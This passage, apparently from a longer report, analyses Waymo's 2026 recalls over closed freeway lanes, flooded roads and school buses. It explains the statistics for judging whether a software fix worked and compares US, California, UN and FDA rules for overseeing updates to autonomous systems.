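NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency wants to find out whether the update worked and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. It has not concluded that the remedy failed.

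Most incidents can come after a fix even if the fix helped. Suppose cars with the faulty software passed 18 school buses in nine weeks, and the updated cars passed 28 in the next 35 school weeks. About 61 per cent of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 2 to 0.8. If the fleet was also driving more, the rate per encounter might have fallen further. If NHTSA's count stopped in early 2026, a majority after the fix would be much more worrying, because the period after the fix would be shorter. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

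Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. At Austin's earlier rate, there would have been around 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. The absence of citations would therefore be good evidence of improvement, even if police had cited only half of the cases. It would be weaker evidence if the districts had become less careful in checking their recordings.

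Waymo's reply is also compatible with NHTSA's count if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026. In that case, something other than the November update, such as later software or better instructions for remote assistants, may have reduced the number of passings. To judge the original remedy, NHTSA would have to sort the later incidents by cause. The fix would have failed if cars drove on because they again calculated that they were in the way, whereas wrong answers from remote assistants would be a second problem that the recall did not cover.

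## Waymo on closed freeway lanes and flooded roads: restriction, repair and withdrawal

Like the school-bus violations, driving into closed freeway lanes continued after Waymo had installed a fix. In spring 2026 some of its cars entered freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, changed the software and started again, but more cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. The company also restricted driving where roads might flood, before it had a software fix for that problem.

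Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, added that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different there. Waymo caused a distribution shift itself by opening freeways to its cars, because this changed the mix of situations they met.

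### Thirteen entries and a repair

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for its June recall, Waymo reports that a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April. Five more did the same on 19 April. The road works were planned, so in principle Waymo could have known about them before the cars set out. Its Field Safety Committee, which handles urgent fixes and restrictions, limited freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them.

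On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For example, a car might treat a slow truck ahead as the greater danger and drive between the cones to avoid it.

The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that freeway rides stopped in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo narrowed the cars' operating limits but kept them carrying passengers on surface streets.

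The new software, which Waymo began to install on 16 June, made three main changes:

- The cars recognise freeway construction zones better.
- They give construction zones more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- They slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

Slowing down matters because the defect included driving fast through the zones. CBS News quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights in May, and which police then chased.

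A lower speed also gives a remote assistant more time to help. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, points out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that communication delays become a big problem at 70 miles an hour. A car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds at that speed, and about 110 metres at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's June remedy also let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered a construction zone, and improved the company's procedures for keeping cars out of planned construction zones.

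Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software. Waymo doesn't say whether only updated cars returned to the freeways in the first four days. In the filing, it also doesn't describe the tests it used to decide the repair was ready.

### Eight more entries, new limits and another three

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October–6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
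| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating limits to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymos from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo announces a suspension in its other freeway markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. The fault, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), sounds much like the one Waymo had tried to repair in June.

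The June repair may still have helped. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But it restricted freeway driving for part of the first period, and it may have driven far more on freeways in the second. In August it expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). If the cars met three times as many closures in the autumn, the number of entries per closure would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

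The autumn incidents could also have new causes. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covers the sixth generation too. A later software release may have weakened the repair, or road crews may have marked some closures in ways that the June software didn't recognise. As with the school buses, engineers would have to compare rates across software versions, and in this case across generations of car as well.

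Cars entered closed lanes again three days after the limits of 6 November took effect. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French translation of a Reuters report, describes the limits as a change to the approved scope of operation. Waymo kept some freeway driving but aimed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. An operator can avoid closures this way only if it knows where they are. If a crew moves its cones to another lane or starts work early, the cars again depend on the software that the limits were meant to keep them from relying on.

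*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered closed lanes near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. Waymo's filing reports that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. These may be two groups of cars, or one group that one source misdated. The 9 November date is the better evidence that the new limits failed, because it comes from Waymo itself.

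### The police traffic break

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were making a traffic break. In a traffic break, police slow all the lanes behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that a patrol car does this by zigzagging slowly across the freeway with its lights on, often so that others can clear debris from the road ahead. A car that gets past may reach people who think the road is empty.

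A map of planned closures would not help with a traffic break, because police can start one anywhere and it moves along the road. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A patrol car zigzagging on an ordinary stretch of freeway would not necessarily trigger that detection.

Waymo filed a separate recall on 19 November for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May, in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem by 6 November, almost six months after the collision. Hawkins told KJZZ that Waymo had already sent its fleet an update for the problems that led to the freeway ban. That statement is consistent with the hand-signal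 recall, but Waymo said on 20 November that it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The agency noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. Its order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

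### How much quiet driving is enough?

After a repair, an operator naturally looks for a period without incidents. How long this period needs to be depends on how rare the incidents should be. Suppose each trip has the same probability p of ending up in a closed lane, and the trips are independent. The probability that n trips pass without an entry is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If each trip has probability p of an entry, the chance of seeing none in n trips falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. If p were higher than 3/n, there would have been at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing an entry by now, so 3/n is the 95 per cent upper limit on p. To rule out a rate of one entry per 10,000 trips at that confidence level, the operator needs about 30,000 trips without an entry.

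The figures below are for an invented fleet that makes 5,000 freeway trips a day.

| Rate to rule out | Quiet trips needed | Time needed | Entries a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 3,000 | Less than a day | 1,825 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 30,000 | 6 days | 183 |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 300,000 | 60 days | 18 |
| 1 in 1,825,000 trips | 5.5 million | 3 years | 1 |

Six days without an entry would be enough to rule out a rate of one per 10,000 trips, but a fleet with a rate just below that could still enter a closed lane every other day. Showing that entries happen less than once a year takes three years without one. Adding cars doesn't shorten this, because a larger fleet needs a lower risk per trip to stay below one entry a year. If one entry occurs during the test, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trips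 instead of 30,000.

Most freeway trips provide little evidence about how the car handles closed lanes, because it never encounters one. If one trip in 50 passes a closure, 30,000 trips include 600 encounters, and the upper limit is one entry into a closed lane per 200 encounters. The limit per trip holds only if closures remain as common as they were during those trips, so the operator should count closures as well as trips, as with the stopped school buses.

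We can apply the same reasoning to Waymo's dates. Its June filing describes entries on three dates in the 188 days between the start of public freeway rides and 18 May. The press accounts of the November filing describe none in the 98 days from 25 June to 30 September, although there may have been some. If there were none, and the cars met closures at the same rate as before, the chance of going 98 days without an entry on unchanged software would have been e^(−98 × 3/188), or about 21 per cent. It would have taken 188 days without an entry to bring this chance down to 5 per cent, and the next entries came much sooner.

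This calculation is rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and refers in the filing to "other events" that it doesn't describe. If the fleet drove much more on freeways in the summer than before, a summer without incidents would have been stronger evidence that the repair helped.

### Seven cars in one work zone

The calculation counts dates instead of cars because cars that enter the same construction zone are not independent. They run the same software and encounter the same cones, signs and lights, so a layout that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. Waymo doesn't say whether all seven Bay Area cars entered the same zone on 18 May, but it gives one date and one description for all of them.

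A standard formula for the number of independent observations that n related ones are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results for two cars in the same zone. It is 0 if one car's result provides no information about the other's, and 1 if both always do the same. With ρ at 0.9, seven cars provide as much information as 7/6.4, or about 1.1, independent observations. An operator that treated them as seven would greatly overestimate its evidence about the rate of entry. As with 50 drones in one storm, a single unusual place could also trigger a shift alert.

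Successful trips have the same problem. If 1,000 cars drive correctly past one closure, the operator learns a lot about that closure but not much about others. Suppose the invented fleet's 600 encounters were at only 60 construction zones. If every car does the same thing at a given zone, 60 zones without an entry put an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the share of zones that would mislead the cars. Treating the 600 encounters as independent would give a limit of 0.5 per cent, which is ten times too low.

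The number of cars still matters, because each one that enters a closed lane is another chance to hit a worker. Since the cars are similar, the operator can block that stretch of road for the rest of the fleet after the first entry, without knowing why the car went in. If cars reach the zone every five minutes and the operator needs 12 minutes to detect the entry and send out the block, three cars enter instead of seven. Waymo's June filing doesn't give the times of the entries, so we can't tell how many a quick block would have prevented.

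### Testing a repair when the cars are off the freeway

Waymo ran no driverless freeway trips between 19 May and 25 June, so it could not learn from such trips whether its repair worked. The suspension would have stopped entries into closed lanes even with the old software. Since n is zero for this period, the formula 3/n gives no limit on the rate of entries.

A partial restriction can be more misleading, because the cars are still driving and the number of entries falls. Suppose a fleet meets 100 closures a week and enters 5 per cent of them. New limits then keep it away from 80 of them. Entries fall from five a week to one, although the software is as likely as before to enter a closure it meets. If the operator installs a repair in the same week, it could easily credit the repair with the whole improvement.

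Engineers therefore have to get their evidence from tests before a restart. They can begin by replaying recordings of the known entries into closed lanes and checking that the new software stays out. Because they probably designed the repair with these cases in mind, they also need to vary the cones, lighting and traffic in simulation, and set up unfamiliar closures on a test track.

After that, the cars need to encounter real closures with a trained person behind the wheel. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue this kind of freeway testing, and Engadget reports that it may do so outside California. The test cars can look for closures. If 20 cars each pass 15 closures a night, they will have 3,000 encounters in ten nights. The invented fleet would need 150,000 ordinary trips, or 30 days, to have as many. The test cars should visit many different construction zones, for the reason given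 above.

When a human driver is in the car, a count of how often it enters closed lanes can miss the software's mistakes, because the driver may take over just before the cones. Engineers have to replay each takeover in simulation to find out what the software would have done. The number of takeovers alone is not a good measure either because, as with the robot arms, it depends on how cautious the drivers are.

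Once the tests are good enough, the operator can return to freeways in stages, but the safest stages produce the least evidence about the repair. If crews mostly close lanes at night, a daytime-only restart will have few incidents whether or not the repair works. After a minimum number of encounters with closed lanes, the operator could send a few cars out at night. It would also help to decide in advance which failures will restrict or end the restart. For example, the operator could block a site if a car enters a closed lane there, and suspend freeway service again if cars do so at two different sites.

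California's conditions are less specific. Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action, and the DMV will review its evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. CBS News reports no required number of trips or closures and no limit on errors. A fixed number would be easier to check, but Waymo could meet it by driving past the same easy closures many times, so the DMV would also need to specify how varied the closures must be.

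As of 30 November, Rivers reported that the freeway suspension was still in force and that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, the day the Field Safety Committee began to review the Phoenix entries, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. This happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Nobody was injured.

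In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop after detecting floodwater. A car that enters deep water can lose control even if it has slowed down. Because the mistake was in how the car responded to water it had already detected, training its perception system on more pictures of floods would not necessarily have helped.

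Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more times and places with a high risk of floods on faster roads. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. By then every affected car had the restriction, which Waymo calls an interim remedy.

Waymo acted after one flooded-road event, without waiting for a shift alert or a second event. This was reasonable because the next flood could have injured passengers. But Waymo's account mentions no restriction on the closed ramps in Phoenix between the entry on 11 April and the five entries on 19 April. Waymo doesn't say when it learned of the first entry, so we can't tell whether it could have prevented the others.

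The flood filing also shows that a restriction can replace a repair in a recall. Waymo wrote that new cars "operate using the latest scope of operation", meaning that they had the same fault but were also under the limits that were supposed to keep them away from floods. It used the same words in the version of the freeway filing that NHTSA received on 17 June. In the July version, after the update, Waymo wrote instead that new cars "receive the latest software release".

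NHTSA accepted the flood recall in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The agency recorded the interim measures, noted that Waymo had not yet supplied the remedy, and required an amended report describing it.

Waymo's cars were still entering flooded streets in May, after the April restriction, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas, according to CBS News. Unlike the freeway suspension, this was a withdrawal, because it took the cars out of service in those places altogether. Waymo's weather controls and maps may have missed the places that flooded. But the April restriction was for faster roads, so if the flooded streets were slow ones, it may have worked as intended and been too narrow. CBS News doesn't give the streets' speed limits.

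Flooded roads are harder to avoid than freeways. An operator can exclude every freeway by checking planned routes, but it can't be sure which roads will flood, because that depends on rain, drains and the shape of the ground. Suppose a storm floods ten roads in a city. Closing mapped low-lying underpasses to the cars might keep them off eight of those roads while leaving almost all other roads open. Stopping all service during flood warnings would keep them off all ten, but it would also cancel thousands of trips on dry roads.

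| Measure | What Waymo changed | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of freeway driving | No driverless freeway trips | Only if a car takes a freeway by mistake |
| Freeway limits of 6 November | Less exposure to closed lanes | When a closure is missing from Waymo's information |
| June freeway software | Recognition, priorities and speed | When a closure looks unlike those the engineers prepared for |
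| Flood limits of 20 April | Fewer trips near likely floods on faster roads | When water collects somewhere unexpected |
| Pauses in Georgia and Texas | No service there | When Waymo resumes before the roads are safe |

The software repair for floods was still in development when Waymo filed its report in May. Rivers mentions the flood recall at the end of November but doesn't report a finished repair. Once Waymo has one, driving without incidents will take even longer to show that it works than on freeways, because a dry summer brings few floods and all the cars in a city meet the same storm. Engineers would have to rely mainly on simulation and test tracks they can flood.

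### Waymo's safety argument

Waymo argues that these incidents should be weighed against a very good overall record. Potter reports that the company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also put more cars on the road.

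Waymo also says problems like these are largely isolated. CNN reports in Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that its analysis in June found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle easily. Waymo replied that the overwhelming majority of its rides are smooth and uneventful. A fleet that makes millions of trips can have hundreds of such incidents even if almost all of its rides go smoothly.

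As with the school buses, the overall record is less informative about this hazard, because the part from before November 2025 comes mainly from surface streets, and even on freeways the cars rarely meet a closed lane. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 24 entries of 2026. Even if we generously treat those entries as independent, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 12 per cent.

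Baron reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other chief executive, believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are transparent about safety. Waymo could have been more transparent in May. It didn't disclose details of the construction-zone incidents when it suspended freeway driving, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and the public learned them from the recall filing in June.

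The best argument against a long suspension is that passengers may travel with human drivers instead. Suppose the invented fleet stops its 5,000 daily freeway trips for 30 days, and all its passengers take the same freeways with human drivers. If human drivers have one serious crash per million trips, we would expect 0.15 serious crashes in those 150,000 trips. If the driverless cars have 95 per cent fewer, excluding any in closed lanes, we would expect 0.0075. The suspension would therefore add about 0.14 serious crashes. At Waymo's autumn pace, it would also prevent about eight entries into closed lanes, so it would reduce serious crashes overall only if more than about 1.8 per cent of such entries lead to one.

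Nobody knows whether the real risk per entry is above or below 1.8 per cent, and 24 entries without a collision are too few to show which. Also, unlike passengers, who choose to travel by freeway, road workers don't choose to have a driverless car in a closed lane. If many passengers took a Waymo on surface streets instead, the suspension would add fewer crashes and be justified at a lower risk per entry. Waymo could estimate how many did so by checking its booking records for former freeway passengers who still ride with it.

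## Legal rules on monitoring, software changes and withdrawal

In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off the freeways on its own initiative. In November California removed them from the freeways, and Waymo filed a federal recall eight days later. The state's action and the recall come from different laws. Federal recall law deals with dangerous faults in vehicles, while California issues the permits that driverless cars need to operate there. A new United Nations regulation will apply to similar cars in many other countries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise software changes to medical devices in advance, an approach that could also suit robots.

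| Rules | Monitoring | Reporting | Changes that need approval | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recall law | No set method | Safety defects within five working days, serious crashes within five days | None | NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation |
| California's 2026 rules | The state of each driverless car and its communication link | Federal defect reports the same day, police notices within 72 hours, mileage every quarter | Seven kinds, mostly wider operating limits | The state, immediately if the hazard is imminent |
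| UN regulation | Safety performance throughout the system's life | Listed safety events and continuing performance | The original system, and updates that affect what the authority approved | National authorities |
| FDA rules | Complaints and malfunctions | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | The FDA |

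### When a software fix becomes a recall

A US vehicle maker certifies for itself that a car meets federal safety standards, and it doesn't need NHTSA's permission to sell the car or update its software. If it later finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, it must report the defect within five working days, notify owners and provide a free remedy. Waymo decided to issue its flood recall on Friday 24 April 2026 and, according to NHTSA's letter accepting the recall, reported it on Friday 1 May, the last day allowed.

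A software update counts as a recall remedy if it fixes a safety defect, however the maker delivers it. In September 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update to help them detect the lights of emergency vehicles, without filing a recall. NHTSA wrote to Tesla the next month that a maker must file a recall if an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. A maker therefore doesn't have to report an update that only makes braking smoother, but must report one that keeps cars from passing stopped school buses, even if every car has already received it.

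The five-day deadline starts when the maker decides that a defect exists, which can be long after the first incident. Waymo decided on the school-bus recall 71 days after the first known event and 33 days after it chose to release an urgent fix. The duty also applies once a maker should have recognised the defect, even if it never decides that one exists, but NHTSA would then have to show what the maker should have known and when.

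Defects are harder to define in learned software, because every retraining corrects some mistakes and a few of those mistakes may be dangerous. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal use. Whether the number is significant depends partly on how serious the failures are, so no fixed failure rate makes a mistake a defect. Waymo's flood recall, for example, followed a single event.

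After a recall, the maker must send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. The reports mainly give the number of vehicles that have received the remedy, which makes sense when mechanics have to replace a part in each car. Waymo can update its whole fleet within days, so its figure can reach 100 per cent whether or not the update works. NHTSA has to open a separate inquiry to find out whether the update works, as it did in the school bus case.

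NHTSA can order a recall if a manufacturer refuses to start one, but it must first investigate and let the manufacturer respond. It does not issue operating permits, so it cannot suspend one overnight.

### California's permits

California adopted its current rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). To get a permit, a company has to test its cars on public roads and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough.

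The full rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, list the changes that need approval once a company has its permit. It must apply again before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation
- adds a type of road, an area or a vehicle model
- raises the top speed by more than 15 mph
- removes a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- changes the days or hours of operation.

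Retraining is not on the list, so a company could replace its entire driving model without asking permission, provided the cars gained no new functions and stayed within the same limits. Read literally, the last item covers shorter hours as well as longer ones, which is odd. A company presumably doesn't need permission to leave its cars parked, but the wording could make it hesitate to adopt a restriction like the one Austin's school district wanted.

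For most cars, the new application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 miles of testing. Completing 25,000 miles without an incident rules out only incident rates above about one per 8,300 miles (at 95 per cent confidence). The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence about rare hazards.

The rules also deal with owners who postpone updates. A company that sells or leases autonomous cars must not let them drive themselves on public roads until they have every safety update it has validated and released. This wouldn't affect Tesla's FSD as a driver-assistance system, because the rules apply only to cars that can drive themselves.

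Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Koopman, in Rodriguez's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), points out that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the consequences of a citation are what matter. The notices could help the DMV spot a pattern that a company has missed. But the form has no field for the software version, so the DMV would have to request that information before looking for a regression.

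### Restrictions, suspensions and emergency zones

The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours, or require a person in each car. It usually gives 30 days' notice. If it finds an imminent hazard, as it did with Waymo on freeways, it can act immediately. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts the restriction once it is satisfied, based on the company's data, that the company has addressed the problem.

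The DMV may also immediately suspend any cars with an open federal recall of their driving system. This could discourage companies from reporting defects early. When Waymo filed its flood recall, it had restricted its cars but had no software remedy, so under this rule the DMV could have suspended those operating in California. A company that installs a fix first, and only then decides that there was a defect, faces much less risk of suspension. Because the power is discretionary, the DMV could reduce the problem by announcing that it won't suspend cars whose interim restrictions are working.

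Emergency officials can act faster by sending a company a message marking out an area. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it, though a car stuck in traffic may take longer to get out. Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026) describes a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic signals failed and Waymo cars blocked intersections. With an emergency zone, officials could have cleared the area without waiting for the company to detect a shift or find its cause.

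### How Cruise lost its permits

An earlier case shows how much these powers depend on what a company tells the regulator. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise initially showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

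Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its January 2024 report, the firm found that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video, but that internet problems had probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and didn't mention it, because they expected regulators to see it in the video. The firm criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had intended to deceive them.

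The finding about intent deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the inquiry. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, and in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

Under the 2026 rules, companies must give the DMV the full crash report they send to NHTSA, and each car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This minimum doesn't cover what happens after the collision, which was the worst part of the Cruise case. The DMV can ask for more video, but only if it knows there is a reason to ask.

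The suspension also came about two weeks before Cruise recalled 950 cars, in November 2023, to change how their software responded after a collision. If the DMV could have acted only through a recall, it would have had to wait for Cruise or NHTSA.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted identical rules for self-driving cars under two treaties in June 2026. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, doesn't provide for mutual recognition. The rules don't cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD).

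The version for the 1958 agreement is Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It was not yet in force in late 2026, but a UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. That fits the usual delay of about seven months between adoption and entry into force, since GlobalAutoRegs expects regulations adopted in March to take effect on 20 October.

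The United States voted for the rules, but they will be binding there only if NHTSA writes them into federal regulations. The agency is instead working on voluntary guidance and taking public comments on the topics until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A maker needs a safety management system, an organised way to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and check that the response worked. UN News (2026) reports that auditors will examine this system and that it must cover the whole life of the product. The maker must also monitor its vehicles in use and report on their performance. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules rely on a safety case instead of a single pass mark for performance. Makers can therefore choose measures that suit their vehicles, but their results are harder to compare.

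The European Commission has proposed indicators that could make the monitoring more specific. Researchers tested some of them on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash looks riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. These indicators could reveal a growing danger before anyone is hurt. But they could miss a fault such as driving past a stopped school bus, because the car may keep a safe distance from everything while doing so.

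An older UN regulation, No. 156, requires makers to check whether a software update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the maker may need a new or extended approval before release. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities audit how a company develops and changes its AI, so they would not have to re-approve each model update. Auditors might discover that a company never repeats old tests on new software, but the audit would not show whether the next model is safe. GlobalAutoRegs lists system updates and the practical side of monitoring among the topics for later work.

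National authorities enforce the rules, since the UN can't stop a car. The authority that approved a system can withdraw the approval, and another country in the 1958 agreement can ban vehicles that don't match the approved type until the maker corrects them.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA normally reviews a change to a medical device's software before release if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*), which is a problem for makers that want to retrain a model regularly. Since 2022 the law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes and how the maker will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, so the maker can later make those changes without a new submission (Federal Register, 2024).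 The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding, but an authorised plan becomes part of what the FDA has approved.

The plan has three parts. The description of modifications states what may change. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the modification protocol covers data, retraining, tests and update procedures. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

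No law requires such a plan for a warehouse robot, but the operator of the invented fleet of 1,000 picking robots could use one. Suppose the operator had written it before the supplier switched to glossy bags.

| Part of the plan | What the operator writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The picking policy may be retrained for new packaging. The cameras, suction cups, and speed and force limits stay the same. |
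| Modification protocol: data and training | Use picks from at least 20 robots with sound suction cups, and keep 2,000 picks of the new packaging for testing. |
| Modification protocol: tests | Allow at most 65 failures in those 2,000 picks, no clear decline on old packaging and no movement beyond the limits. |
| Modification protocol: release | Start with ten robots, then 100, then the rest. Go back to the old version if failures rise. |
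| Impact assessment | Fewer dropped bags, against the risk that robots grip too hard or lose old skills. Fixed force limits reduce the first risk and tests on old packaging the second. |

When the failure rate jumps from 3 to 5 per cent, the operator collects data for two weeks, retrains the policy and runs the tests. If the new policy's true failure rate on glossy bags is 4 per cent or more, it has at most about a 5 per cent chance of passing the first test. If the rate is back to 3 per cent, the chance is about 75 per cent. Once the policy passes the tests, the operator can release it without waiting for approval, because the reviewer has already agreed to the tests.

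Suppose the engineers find that the robots hold glossy bags better when they press harder than the force limit allows. Letting them press that hard is outside the plan, so it needs a new review. The operator would also need a new review to let the robots work closer to people, even if the policy stayed the same.

The plan's value depends on the tests it requires. A plan for Waymo that allowed "better prediction of other road users" could have authorised the faulty August 2025 release, unless the reviewer had insisted on tests of the whole car around stopped buses. GlobalAutoRegs also describes Japanese concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the entire driving task. Retraining such a model for fog might change how it behaves at a crossing, so it is hard to describe the change narrowly or know which old skills to retest.

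After the FDA authorises a device, its maker must still report serious injuries. The FDA can also order the maker to stop distributing a device that is likely to cause serious harm.

### Delayed fixes and untested updates

The school-bus case supports both sides of the argument about prior approval. Waymo could issue its faulty August release without a regulator's approval, but it could also start installing the fix within six days of deciding to release it, because the fix needed no approval either.

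If the fix had needed the procedure that California uses for wider operating limits, Waymo could have waited 12 weeks, because the DMV has 30 business days to say whether an application is complete and another 30 to request corrections. Over those 12 weeks, at the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would have illegally passed about 18 more school buses in Austin alone.

Prior approval might not catch bad releases reliably enough to justify that delay, because a regulator would mainly see the company's own test results. Whatever tests Waymo ran on the August release did not stop it from going out. A regulator with its own secret set of test scenarios could catch more faults, but it would need the staff to keep adding new scenarios.

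Waiting for approval is dangerous mainly when the old software keeps running without restrictions. Amazon's drones stayed grounded until the Federal Aviation Administration approved their new software, so none flew on suspect readings. Operators should therefore be free to restrict their machines immediately, but need approval before lifting a serious restriction. California's rules come close to this, except for their wording on hours.

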